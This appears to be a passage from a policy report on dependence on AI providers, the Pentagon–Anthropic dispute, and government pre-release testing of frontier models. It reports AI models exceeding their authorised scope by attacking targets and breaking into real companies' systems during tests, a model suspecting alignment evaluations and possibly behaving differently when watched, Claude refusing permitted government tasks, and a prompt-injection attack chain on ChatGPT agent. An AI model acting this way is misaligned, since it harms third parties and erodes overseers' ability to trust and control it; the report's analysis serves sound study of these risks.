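Each firm does better with the shared ranking whatever its rival does, so both buy it. Each then has a 42.5% chance of hiring the strong applicant, compared with 44% if neither had bought it. The strong applicant gets a job 85% of the time instead of 88%. A second firm with its own ranking might notice someone the first overlooked, but with the shared ranking it repeats the first firm's mistake.

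Kleinberg and Raghavan prove more generally that, however accurate two firms' own rankings of applicants are, there is a more accurate shared ranking that both firms will rationally choose, even though they would hire better people on average if each used its own. The theorem has two conditions. When two independent rankings disagree about first place, the first applicant on either list must be better on average than the second. A firm that hires second must also do better when its rival uses a less accurate ranking.

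Under the theorem, a shared ranking can still help firms if it is accurate enough. In the example, a shared ranking that was right 80% of the time would give each firm a 45% chance, which is better than 44%. Kim and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they simulated hiring with their CV ratings. The firms collectively hired the best people when they used the newest models from different companies. These models made more similar errors than randomly chosen models but were also more accurate. The firms did worst when they all used the same randomly chosen model.

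### One system built from many models

Raghavan has since argued that the critics of monoculture go too far. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026), he and the philosopher Brian Hedden point out that a single system can combine many models. If ten firms each have their own scoring model, they can average the ten scores and all use the result. Each decision then uses information from all ten models instead of just one.

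Hedden and Raghavan tested this by simulating hiring from a pool of 1,000 candidates whose true quality was known. The combined system chose the best people, followed closely by the separate models, and one ordinary shared model came last. They concede that combining models may be impractical, since somebody has to collect all the information that the firms would have gathered separately.

The simulation assumes that the models' errors are independent, which makes averaging unusually effective. Averaging ten scores reduces the error to about a third of a single score's if the errors are independent, but only to about two thirds if they have a correlation of 0.4. Correlated errors also remove some of the advantage of using separate models, as Hedden and Raghavan note.

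Hedden and Raghavan also reject the common objection that monoculture shuts more people out of work. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 firms that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants, and about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, even when the firms used a mixture of models. If the firms had chosen independently, only 0.3% would have got none. Hedden and Raghavan reply that the number of jobs stays the same, so if some people miss out, others get hired instead.

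This reply works for hiring because a firm cannot employ somebody who has taken another job. Fraud checks have no such limit. If every bank's model flags the same kind of honest customer as a criminal, all the banks can block that customer, and no other customer gains a place. The banks can also all miss the same kind of fraud.

The argument for a combined system is about the quality of decisions and doesn't address several infrastructure risks. If every firm depends on the combined system, it is a single point of failure, and a faulty update reaches all of them. It may also stop working when any one of its models does. Five models that are each available 99% of the time and fail independently are all available at once only about 95% of the time, so engineers have to make sure the system can run without one of them. An attacker who finds a payment pattern that fools the combined score can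 use it against every bank. Hedden and Raghavan mention computer security only as an analogy, and their simulations include no attackers or outages.

A bank could get some of both benefits by combining several models and running the combination separately from other banks. But if all the banks combine the same few models, they will still tend to make the same mistakes.

### What a buyer can measure

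Published error correlations vary so much by task that they are only a starting point. The lender can run its own test on a few hundred past cases whose correct answers it knows. The cases should be recent, so that the models are unlikely to have seen the answers in training, and the questions should have the same form as in daily use.

Suppose the main model gets 50 of 500 yes-or-no cases wrong. The lender is considering two others, North and South. North gets 40 wrong, 30 of which the main model also gets wrong. South gets 60 wrong, but the main model gets only 15 of those wrong.

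| | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| Errors if it replaces the main model | 40 | 60 |
| Main model's errors that it exposes by disagreeing | 20 | 35 |
| Cases on which the two models disagree | 30 | 80 |

North is the better replacement during an outage, but South is better at catching the main model's mistakes. Checking with South gives employees 50 more cases to review but exposes only 15 more errors, so the choice of checker depends on what a missed error costs. A lender that compared only overall accuracy would choose North for both jobs.

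If the lender wants to combine several models, it should also count the cases that all of them get wrong. Chen recommends this test because it shows the most that any vote or router could gain, before the customer pays to build one. But a small sample can miss these cases. Even if none appear in a sample of 300, the true rate could still be about 1%.

Some checks work without known answers. Gorbett and colleagues suggest asking each model about two statements of which exactly one must be true. The lender could ask whether payment A is larger than a customer's average payment, and then whether it is equal to or below that average. If both models say yes to both questions, they must both be wrong about the same one. But the check misses a model that gets both answers the wrong way round, because its answers are still consistent. The lender therefore still needs people to examine a random sample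 of the cases on which its models agree, and it should repeat the tests whenever a provider changes one of the models.

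## Losing a provider by decision: the Pentagon and Anthropic

A customer can also lose a model that works well if someone decides to end the arrangement. In February 2026, the US government ordered its agencies to stop using Anthropic's Claude after the company refused to drop two limits on military use. The Pentagon took about seven months to replace Claude.

### From contract terms to a ban

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes in detail what followed. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon had always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon finds and attacks targets without a human decision. The Pentagon worked under those terms, gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance and,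 in July 2025, awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million.

That autumn the two sides discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI portal, and the Pentagon asked for a contract that allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law did not foresee. An official quoted in Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) replied that both categories had large grey areas and that the Pentagon could not negotiate individual uses with a supplier.

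On 24 February 2026 the secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to accept. Otherwise he would designate it a supply chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly refused on the 26th. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. Hegseth added that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic.

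The formal designations came in early March. Anthropic (2026) explained to the appeals court that there were two, under separate laws. The lawsuits over them went to different courts.

| | Title 10, section 3252 | Title 41, section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Whose interference counts as a risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What the Pentagon may do | Exclude a supplier from national security systems | Bar contracts and subcontracts that use the supplier |
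| Which court heard the case | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
| Outcome in 2026 | Court set the designation aside on 27 August | Court upheld the exclusion 2–1 on 25 September |

The California court had suspended the first designation in March, but the appeals court refused to suspend the second. MeriTalk reports that the refusal kept contractors from using Claude on defence contracts.

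On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the appeals court to rehear the case. It argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, without any evidence of hostility, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Seventeen former officials supported the request, according to Vincent (2026) in the defence news outlet DefenseScoop. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court appears not to have decided on the petition by early December, so the Pentagon could still exclude Claude.

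### Whether a supplier's limits are a security risk

The government argues that a supplier able to restrict or alter its model is itself a danger. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, wrote in a memorandum that the company could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. Michael later said that Anthropic had expected the Pentagon to call for permission whenever it needed an exception to the two limits.

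The majority in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) accepted that the risk was real. The restrictions Anthropic trains into Claude had stopped it from doing tasks for government users more than once. A disagreement about whether the contract allowed Claude's use in a military operation abroad had also left the Pentagon unsure that the model would perform as needed. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) makes a similar argument for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supported the government in court. Thayer says the California ruling gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a supplier of critical AI reserves control over lawful military uses.

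Judge Lin, who decided the California case, found almost no technical basis for this fear. The copies of Claude in the Pentagon's systems do not change, and Anthropic cannot see what users type, alter the model or shut it down. A new version must completely replace the old one, after the Pentagon and its cloud suppliers have tested it. The two limits existed only in the contract, and Anthropic could not enforce them technically. The 2025 refusals that the government cited came from the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using, and Anthropic helped to fix the problem. The government eventually conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other model whose inner workings nobody can fully inspect.

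The remaining issue was trust. Lin concluded that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it in public, violating the company's right to free speech. As evidence, she cited the secretary's attack on Anthropic's "arrogance" and an email Michael sent the day after the designation, which said the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

The appeals majority drew the opposite conclusion from much the same events. In a passage reproduced in Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), it noted that Anthropic had argued for limits on AI since its founding and had still won a large contract, and that the Pentagon acted only when Anthropic refused a contract term. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, did not decide the free speech question because she thought the law did not authorise the exclusion. *Why Anthropic Is Asking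 for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) also criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary at key points even though Congress had described the threats it had in mind.

The government's concern about trained-in behaviour is reasonable, because a model can refuse a task even if the contract allows it, and tests before deployment will not find every case. But other developers also train their models to refuse some requests, so this is a reason to test all of them and keep an alternative. The fear of a shutdown in mid-operation is much less justified, given how the Pentagon runs its copies of the model. A buyer may still reasonably prefer a supplier that accepts its terms, and Lin agreed that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier. The order against all business with Anthropic is harder to defend, and the government conceded that no statute supported it.

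An ordinary commercial customer is more exposed than the Pentagon was. The online lender has no copy of its model, so its provider can cut off access immediately by cancelling one credential. The lender's gateway would treat this like an outage and switch to the backup, but the main service would never come back. The lender therefore needs a notice period in its contract as well as failover software.

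### Seven months to replace one model

Fortune (2026) reported in early March that Claude had until recently been the only AI model authorised for classified settings. Michael described a "whoa moment" when the department's leaders realised how much they depended on one supplier. Claude was also part of Maven, the data company Palantir's system for analysing intelligence and helping select targets. Air Force Times (2026) reported that Maven used many prompts and workflows built with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, and that Palantir would have to rebuild parts of its software.

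Some civilian agencies cut off access on the day of the president's order or within a week. On 2 March, three days after the order, the Department of Health and Human Services was telling staff to work out what depended on Claude and what could replace it. European banks have to consider these questions before they sign a contract for an important service.

The Pentagon gave its own offices 180 days from 5 March, until 1 September, to replace Anthropic's tools. *It would take the Pentagon months to replace Anthropic's AI tools*, a press report from before the designation, estimated three months or longer, while users quoted in Capacity said up to 18 months. In mid-March the Pentagon's chief AI officer said that even starting would take more than a month, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). Meanwhile, the military reportedly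 kept using Claude in the war with Iran (Ticong, 2026, *Pentagon Used Anthropic's Claude in Iran War Despite Federal Ban*), although it had called the model an unacceptable risk.

About 90% of the classified work had moved off Anthropic by 10 September, Michael told reporters, and Maven had moved months earlier. Maven's users now had OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). ChatGPT and Grok had also joined Google's Gemini on GenAI.mil, which handles unclassified work, on 31 August (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*). The BBC reported on 5 October that the Pentagon had stopped using Claude, about a month after the target (cited in 정, 2026, *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*).

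The Pentagon does not seem to have published what it lost by switching. Michael said the change had "been great", that Maven's users preferred the newer ChatGPT to Claude, and that Grok was much faster than both. But he had led the break with Anthropic, so he is not a neutral source. The staff who complained are not neutral either, since they liked Claude and, according to Air Force Times, deliberately delayed replacing it. One official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home matched four hours on government systems. But that official also could not build agents on GenAI.mil or connect it to a mailbox, so the model may account for only part of the difference.

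The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic also put private companies' use of Claude in doubt, although the model still worked and Anthropic was willing to provide it. One partner, which had been paying Anthropic millions of dollars a year, switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with worries about the ban. Trade associations told the California court that their members had lost contracts and had no clear guidance on products that already contained work done with Claude.

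Michael called relying on a single model a mistake whatever the merits of the dispute, since another developer may take the lead in any month. Having several suppliers also gives a customer more bargaining power, because it can drop one that objects, whereas with only one approved model it may have to accept the supplier's terms. This protects the Pentagon's operations but makes it harder for a developer to insist on a safety limit that its rivals will waive.

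### What the work of replacement involves

Before an office can replace a model, it has to find where the model is used. Claude was often built into other software, including contractors' products, so an office could depend on it without having bought it. Scientific American describes engineers having to remove each connection separately.

They then have to rewrite the prompts, because people usually adjust these by trial and error to suit one model. An instruction that made Claude list every ship in a report might lead another model to list only the warships. They also have to rework the connections to tools and data, since developers use different formats for describing a tool to a model. In the Pentagon's case, engineers also had to reconsider how to share data with intelligence agencies that used Claude.

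Testing probably takes longer than rewriting. The Pentagon evaluates models by giving them prompts that resemble real work and comparing the results with those of earlier models and people. Staff also have to relearn where the model goes wrong. Suppose a tool searches 1,000 reports for mentions of missile launchers, and 100 reports contain one. The old model misses ten, nearly all in badly scanned pages. Analysts know this, so they read the bad scans themselves and catch eight of the ten. The new model misses only six, but these are in reports that use slang, which nobody thinks to check. Although the new model is more accurate, the number of reports that everyone misses rises from two to six until the analysts learn its weaknesses.

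Classified work also requires security approval for both the company and the system that runs its model. Anthropic's facility clearance took 18 months. A supplier that began the same process after the president's order would have missed the Pentagon's deadline by about a year.

Approving a model in advance can therefore determine whether a replacement is ready on time. Suppose an office has 40 workflows to convert, each takes one team two weeks, and four teams share the work. The conversion takes 20 weeks, or 140 days, which fits within the Pentagon's 180-day limit. If the office must first wait 13 weeks for approval of the new model, the total is 231 days. Having a backup already approved would save those 13 weeks, even if nobody had used it.

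The Pentagon finished much sooner than the 18 months some users predicted. Those users may have exaggerated because they wanted to keep Claude, or the Pentagon may have tested the replacements less thoroughly than the users would have liked. Public evidence doesn't show which explanation is correct.

### A downloadable model as a fallback

An open-weight model is one that its developer lets anyone download. A customer that keeps a copy on its own machines can keep using it if the developer stops offering it, raises its prices or closes. The copy also stays the same until the customer replaces it, so existing prompts and test results remain valid. Some licences restrict certain uses, so the customer should still read the terms.

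Running the model is expensive, however. Suppose the lender picks one with 400 billion weights and stores each in one byte. The weights take up 400 gigabytes, which fills five specialised chips with 80 gigabytes each. The text that the model is processing needs more memory, so the lender rents eight chips. At $2.50 an hour each, they cost about $175,000 a year, and a spare set doubles that. The lender would also need staff to run the machines, fix security faults in the software around the model and watch for misuse. With a second hosted model, the provider does that work, and the lender may pay very little until it uses the model.

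Open-weight models also tend to be weaker than the best closed ones. This matters less for a fallback, which only has to do the essential work adequately for a few weeks or months. The lender could test one on its past fraud cases to find out how many extra payments its staff would need to check. The lender could also use the model for routine daily work, such as summarising old loans, and postpone that work if it needed the machines for fraud checks. This would recover part of the cost of the machines and keep the staff in practice.

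The Pentagon had copies of Claude that Anthropic could not switch off, but it wanted to use them in ways the contract did not allow. An open-weight model with a permissive licence would have avoided that dispute. But its training might still make it refuse some tasks, and no one can find its hidden faults just by reading the weights.

Having its own copy of the model would not have helped a defence contractor keep using Claude for the Pentagon, because the removal order covered all of Anthropic's products on the department's systems, wherever they ran. If the government banned the developer of an open-weight model in the same way, contractors would have to delete their copies. They would need a model from a different developer, already tested and approved for the same work.

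## Government testing of frontier models before release

The Pentagon could test each new version of Claude before installing it, but most customers first see a model on its release day, when attackers can also start using it. Governments have therefore begun to examine frontier models before release. The main US arrangement is voluntary and comes from Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026.

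### What the executive order provides

The order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) applies to "covered frontier models", whose cyber capabilities (their ability to find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems) pass a threshold set through a classified process. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA develop the process, and the NSA's director decides which models count after consulting other officials. The order apparently would not cover a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was mediocre at hacking.

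A participating developer can ask the government whether its model is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", which the developer and the government choose together. For example, a developer might give the government a model on 1 March, let a few banks and power companies use it from 31 March, and release it to the public in May. The order doesn't say how long the partner stage lasts.

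Early access is partly meant to help defenders. If a new model can find an unknown flaw in hospital software, the software's maker needs time to repair it before attackers get the same model. The order also creates a clearinghouse, led by the Treasury, to coordinate efforts to find such flaws and distribute repairs. Under the order, operators such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities should get better access to security tools, including covered models where appropriate.

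The order states that it does not authorise a mandatory licence or clearance for new models. According to Just Security, the president could not lawfully have created one without statutory authority. A developer that declines to take part in testing breaks no rule. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns of gaps if major developers decline, if the definition of a covered model is too narrow, or if the review is too short to find the risks. It adds that a government store of sensitive details about models could attract attackers.

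American officials had tested models before the new order. Since 2024, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, has had access to unreleased models from OpenAI and Anthropic under voluntary agreements, according to the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank. The agreements did not include every frontier developer or provide for publishing the test results, the Congressional Research Service notes. The new order gives the leading roles to the Treasury and the security agencies, which only have to consult CAISI's parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

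### What has happened since June

The government's first big intervention after the order did not follow the order's procedure. Within two weeks, it banned foreigners from using Claude Fable 5, the public version of Anthropic's Mythos 5, a move the Brennan Center (2026) called chaotic. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reports that officials used export control law and apparently acted on a report from Amazon about a jailbreak, a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. They did not rely on a formal test or an agreed threshold. Because the model was already in use, the ban disrupted customers who had done nothing wrong.

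OpenAI's next release was closer to the order's design, although the framework meant to govern such releases did not yet exist. On 26 June the company confirmed that, under pressure from the administration, it would first offer GPT-5.6 only to a limited number of government-vetted organisations, according to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026).

Officials finished the framework by its 1 August deadline, but the White House would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would use it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). It was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covered and whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The second question matters to Britain, whose own institute depends on access to American models.

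Keeping the test questions secret makes sense, because a developer that knew them could train its model to do well on them, and attackers could learn what the government worries about most. There is less reason to keep the rules of participation secret. Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that a coalition from the left and right wants the framework published. Officials largely left open-source developers out of the preview, so a small developer may have to prepare for a review whose rules only its bigger competitors have read.

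The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* describes the framework as "voluntary" in name only. The events of June give this view some support, because a developer that saw the government shut off a competitor's model might not feel free to refuse a request. But there is no public record of which models went through the review or what officials asked for afterwards, so outsiders cannot tell how much pressure the framework itself applies.

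The administration has since added a second voluntary arrangement. In late September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", a four-point plan based on independent audits and internal controls, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The companies are to hire outside auditors by 31 December, and control standards and board reviews have January dates, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. An audit can show whether a company follows its own procedures, but auditors don't necessarily test how the model behaves under attack.

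### The steps of a test

Testers start with a threat model, a description of who might cause harm, how, and with what resources. For the online lender's chat assistant, the threat might be a customer trying to read someone else's account. Sometimes the threat is the model itself. Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the UK government's AI Security Institute tested whether the model would attack targets outside its permitted task when told only to complete a cybersecurity exercise. The institute reported the results in *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026).

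Testers may get access to only the version the public will get, a version without safeguards, or the model's weights. Testing with safeguards on shows what an ordinary attacker could achieve, while testing with them off shows what could happen if someone bypassed the safeguards or stole the model. In the Astra test, the institute switched off the classifiers (separate programs that block dangerous activity) and simulated every action so that nothing could reach a real system.

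Test results depend on how many attempts testers make and how much computing they use for each. In an earlier test, the AI Security Institute gave Claude Mythos Preview up to 100 million tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. The model's performance was still improving at that limit. A model that fails a test might therefore succeed for an attacker who uses more computing.

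After testing, someone has to rate how serious the findings are. OpenAI uses its Preparedness Framework, a company policy for classifying dangerous capabilities. In August 2026, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in Astra, which was then unreleased. This approach is cautious because the developer acts on a danger it has not yet proved.

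Engineers can repair a flaw by fixing the software around the model, adding a filter, suspending suspicious accounts or training the model to refuse certain requests. OpenAI trained Astra to be more cautious with users it had flagged as potentially high risk.

A retest should include both old and new attacks, since a fix may block one wording but miss another with the same meaning. OpenAI tested Astra with both. It reports that Astra failed to refuse 8.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 41% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement, but attackers can try more than once. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of working, someone who made ten attempts would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, and a company that monitors accounts may stop the attacker before one succeeds.

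The last step is the decision to release the model, delay it, restrict it to some customers or add more safeguards. Test results do not always agree. The AI Security Institute found that Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 did. OpenAI reported that, in its own tests, Astra was better aligned than Sol and better at staying within its authorised scope. Both findings could be correct, because the institute tested one kind of situation with the classifiers off, while OpenAI used a wider set of tests. OpenAI released the model. An official with the power to block the release would have had to decide which result mattered more.

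### ChatGPT agent, before and after launch

On 17 July 2025, OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and operate a computer for its user. American and British officials tested it, and OpenAI described their work in a post that September.

CAISI made the main discovery of the American test after the product's launch, although the test is often cited as an example of testing before release. CAISI used early access to learn how the system was built, then attacked the released product and found two previously unknown security flaws. Under certain conditions, the flaws could have let a skilled attacker take control of the computer the agent was using in that session and act as the user on websites where the user was logged in.

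OpenAI's engineers at first thought that other protections made the flaws useless. CAISI's testers got past those protections by combining the flaws, which were conventional, with a prompt injection that made the agent follow the attacker's instructions. The attack succeeded about half the time. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day of hearing about it.

The British institute's work was closer to testing before release, since it began in May 2025, two months before ChatGPT agent launched. The institute tried to defeat the safeguards meant to stop people from getting help with biological weapons, first in ChatGPT agent and later in GPT-5. OpenAI gave it unusually deep access, including to unreleased versions of the safeguards and to models trained not to refuse requests. The institute sent more than a dozen reports of weaknesses, and OpenAI responded with engineering fixes, changes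 to how it enforced its policies, and further training of its classifiers.

CAISI's testers found software faults, which engineers could correct in a day. The British testers were looking for ways to persuade a model, and there may always be another one. A fixed period of 21 or 30 days might be plenty for fixing software faults but far too short for blocking every way to persuade a model.

### Two models against a simulated company

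The British institute published results from Zero Energy, its hardest cyber range, on 1 December 2026. This simulated company network for practising attacks took five months to build, according to Techkoll's *Open AI:s GPT-6 Astra tog sig in i brittiskt testnätverk* (2026). In April, Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete an easier range, a small and weakly defended network. Zero Energy had stronger security controls, and its designers planted no attack route, so the models had to find unintended weaknesses.

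GPT-6.2 Astra took over the network in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 that it completed, and an infrastructure fault stopped the twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. The models had no human help. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports a median cost of $168 for a run with GPT-6.2 Astra. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the fastest run took five hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

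Twelve successes in 12 runs are consistent with a true success rate as low as about 78%. Even that rate would not do much to reassure the owner of such a network, because $10,000 would pay for about 60 runs at $168 each.

Three conditions made the task easier than a real attack with the public version. The institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, no security staff were trying to stop the intrusion, and a setup mistake gave the models more initial access than the designers intended. Defenders could make a big difference, since five hours is long enough to notice an intruder and disconnect a few machines, but many small companies have nobody monitoring their systems overnight.

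The comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol is therefore more informative than the perfect score. If Sol had the same advantages, those advantages can't explain why the newer models succeeded every time and Sol never did. The results are strong evidence that ability has increased rapidly, but weaker evidence of how often the models would get into a well-defended company. The institute believes the results support OpenAI's "Critical" rating for both models.

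The results are also a warning to infrastructure operators about their own networks. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded that organisations must reassess their resilience now, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). A bank can repair its systems and practise responding to an intrusion, even though it can't control when the next model appears or who obtains a version without safeguards.

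### What a test can miss

Failing to find a flaw does not prove that there is none. If testers make 3,000 attempts to get a dangerous answer from a model and none works, they can be 95% confident that the true success rate is below about one in 1,000. At that rate, as many as 1,000 of a million similar attempts by users could still succeed. Even this calculation assumes that users will try the same kinds of attack as the testers, but real attackers look for new ones.

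A model can also change after it is tested. The version of Mythos Preview that Britain's AI Security Institute first tested could not complete Cooling Tower, a range that simulated industrial control systems. The institute later received a newer version, which completed both of the institute's ranges. Anyone who relied on the first result would have underestimated the newer version, which had the same name. A developer can also change a model's abilities without retraining it, for example by connecting it to a new tool or giving it more time to work.

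*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (AI Security Institute, 2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as intended. Its good behaviour in such tests may therefore not carry over to ordinary use.

The ChatGPT agent case supports Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta's complaint that most red teams neglect the system around the model. The attack needed both the model and the ordinary software, neither of which looked as dangerous by itself. CAISI found it because its testers had access to the whole product. A review that gave the NSA only a model and its weights could have missed it.

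The lender's own system is even further from what the government tests. Officials might establish that a model is too weak at hacking to count as a covered model, but they would not learn that the lender had connected it to the payment database, or that employees approve its recommendations without reading them. Testing the model would also have missed the compromise of Amazon's coding assistant in July 2025, because the attacker added harmful instructions to the product and did not change the model. Customers therefore need to test their own systems, as European banks already must for their important functions.

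### Two bills in Congress

Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Act would make government access compulsory. According to the law firm King & Spalding's summary, *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026), a developer would have to give the NSA access to a covered model at least 21 days before putting it on the market, and hand over the weights and the software needed to run them. The bill covers models whose capabilities, including any that someone could add by modifying them, pose serious risks to national security, the economy, or public health or safety. This scope is broader than the order's. A new board based at NIST would design the tests that decide which models qualify.

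The NSA would share guidance that the developer could ignore, and it could not block the release or order repairs. The bill does not specify what happens if the NSA has not finished after 21 days. After seven days' notice, a developer that refused access would face a fine of at least $100,000 for each day the model stayed available without the NSA's guidance. At the minimum rate, a year of fines would total $36.5 million, about 2% of revenue for a company earning $1.7 billion a year. A large developer might prefer to pay if speed mattered enough, unless a court set a much higher fine.

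Representative Jay Obernolte's bill works differently. The text of the House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) contains no government test before release. It relies on disclosure, private inspectors and an emergency power. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and larger developers have more duties:

- Every frontier developer must publish a report when it releases a new model or substantially changes one. The report must give the results of any assessment of catastrophic risk and explain how far outsiders took part.
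- A developer with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI development spending over three years must also publish its safety procedures and pay for an independent audit each year.
- Above $5 billion of revenue and $10 billion of spending, a developer must hire a government-licensed verification organisation, which reports to the Commerce Department at least every six months.

The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in one incident. Qualifying incidents include help with making weapons, cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, and a model escaping its developer's or user's control. If such a risk is imminent, the secretary of commerce could suspend a model's development, release or internal use. A first order could last up to 45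 days, during which the developer could challenge it in court only on constitutional grounds. A final order would last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it. Breaking an order could cost up to $10 million a day.

| | Executive Order 14409 | Secure AI Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force | Bill | Bill |
| Government access before release | Voluntary, up to 30 days before trusted partners get the model | Compulsory, at least 21 days | None required |
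| Who examines the model | Federal agencies, with the NSA deciding which models are covered | NSA | Developer, auditors and licensed verifiers |
| Power to stop a release | None | None | Emergency order for imminent catastrophic risk |

The two bills would complement each other, since only one provides a test and only the other provides the power to act on the results. The FRONTIER Act would also make its emergency orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. If it had been law in June 2026, officials acting against Fable 5 for that reason would have had to issue an order with an expiry date and give Anthropic a hearing if it asked for one. They could still have tried to justify the ban on other grounds. King & Spalding thought Warner's bills were unlikely to pass in their current form before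 the session ended.

### Whether testing should be compulsory

Competition is a good reason to make testing compulsory. A developer that waits a month for officials to examine its model may lose customers to one that doesn't. If everyone has to wait, careful companies are no longer at a disadvantage. The people most at risk from a model that is good at hacking may also have no contract with its developer, so neither the developer nor its customers have enough reason to pay for protecting them. Testing before release is especially valuable for models with downloadable weights, because a developer cannot take back copies that people already have.

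Clear rules could also protect developers. Transformer argues that the administration, after years of opposing AI licensing, has created the worst version of it, an arbitrary system that acts after release. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) calls for more verifiable evidence behind decisions about AI. A law could require officials to test first and state their reasons, which would have made the ban on Fable 5 easier to defend or overturn.

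Critics worry that a government would misuse the power to test models before release. The James Madison Institute argues that any regulatory "choke point" will become a political tool for whichever administration inherits it. It prefers that developers give CAISI access to models with materially new capabilities a few weeks before release, which would need no new law. The worry about political misuse is hard to dismiss because, in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, a federal judge found that officials had punished the company for criticising them.

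Stratfor warns that restrictions on releases could slow American innovation and help Chinese competitors. Delays also keep a useful security tool from defenders, although the order reduces this problem by giving early access to organisations that officials select as trusted partners. Required testing also depends on testers being available. Britain's AI Security Institute paused its riskiest cyber tests after its own agents acted against real people, and could resume most of its testing only around the start of October, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). If the law had required the institute's approval for every release, developers would have had to wait, or the government would have had to waive the rule.

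These objections are stronger against requiring government approval than against requiring access for testing. Passing the tests would not be enough evidence for the government to certify a model as safe, and the power to refuse approval would give officials a lot of influence over a few companies. Under a rule like Warner's, officials would at least see the most capable models, and developers would know how long they had to wait. Such a rule should also give testers access after release, so that they can catch problems like the two flaws in ChatGPT agent, which CAISI found only once the product was in use.

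## When tests of AI models broke into real companies' systems

Testing a model's hacking ability may cause harm if the model reaches real computers. In 2026, models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google broke into outside companies' systems during tests. OpenAI and Anthropic ran their tests without the usual safeguards against hacking.

### Anthropic's four incidents

After OpenAI disclosed a break-in by its own models on 21 July, Anthropic searched 141,006 past test runs in which Claude might have reached the internet. It began the search on 23 July, stopped all its cyber tests that day and had found three incidents by 24 July, according to its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). On 9 September it disclosed a fourth, found in August in transcripts that the first search had missed. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found nothing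 else as serious.

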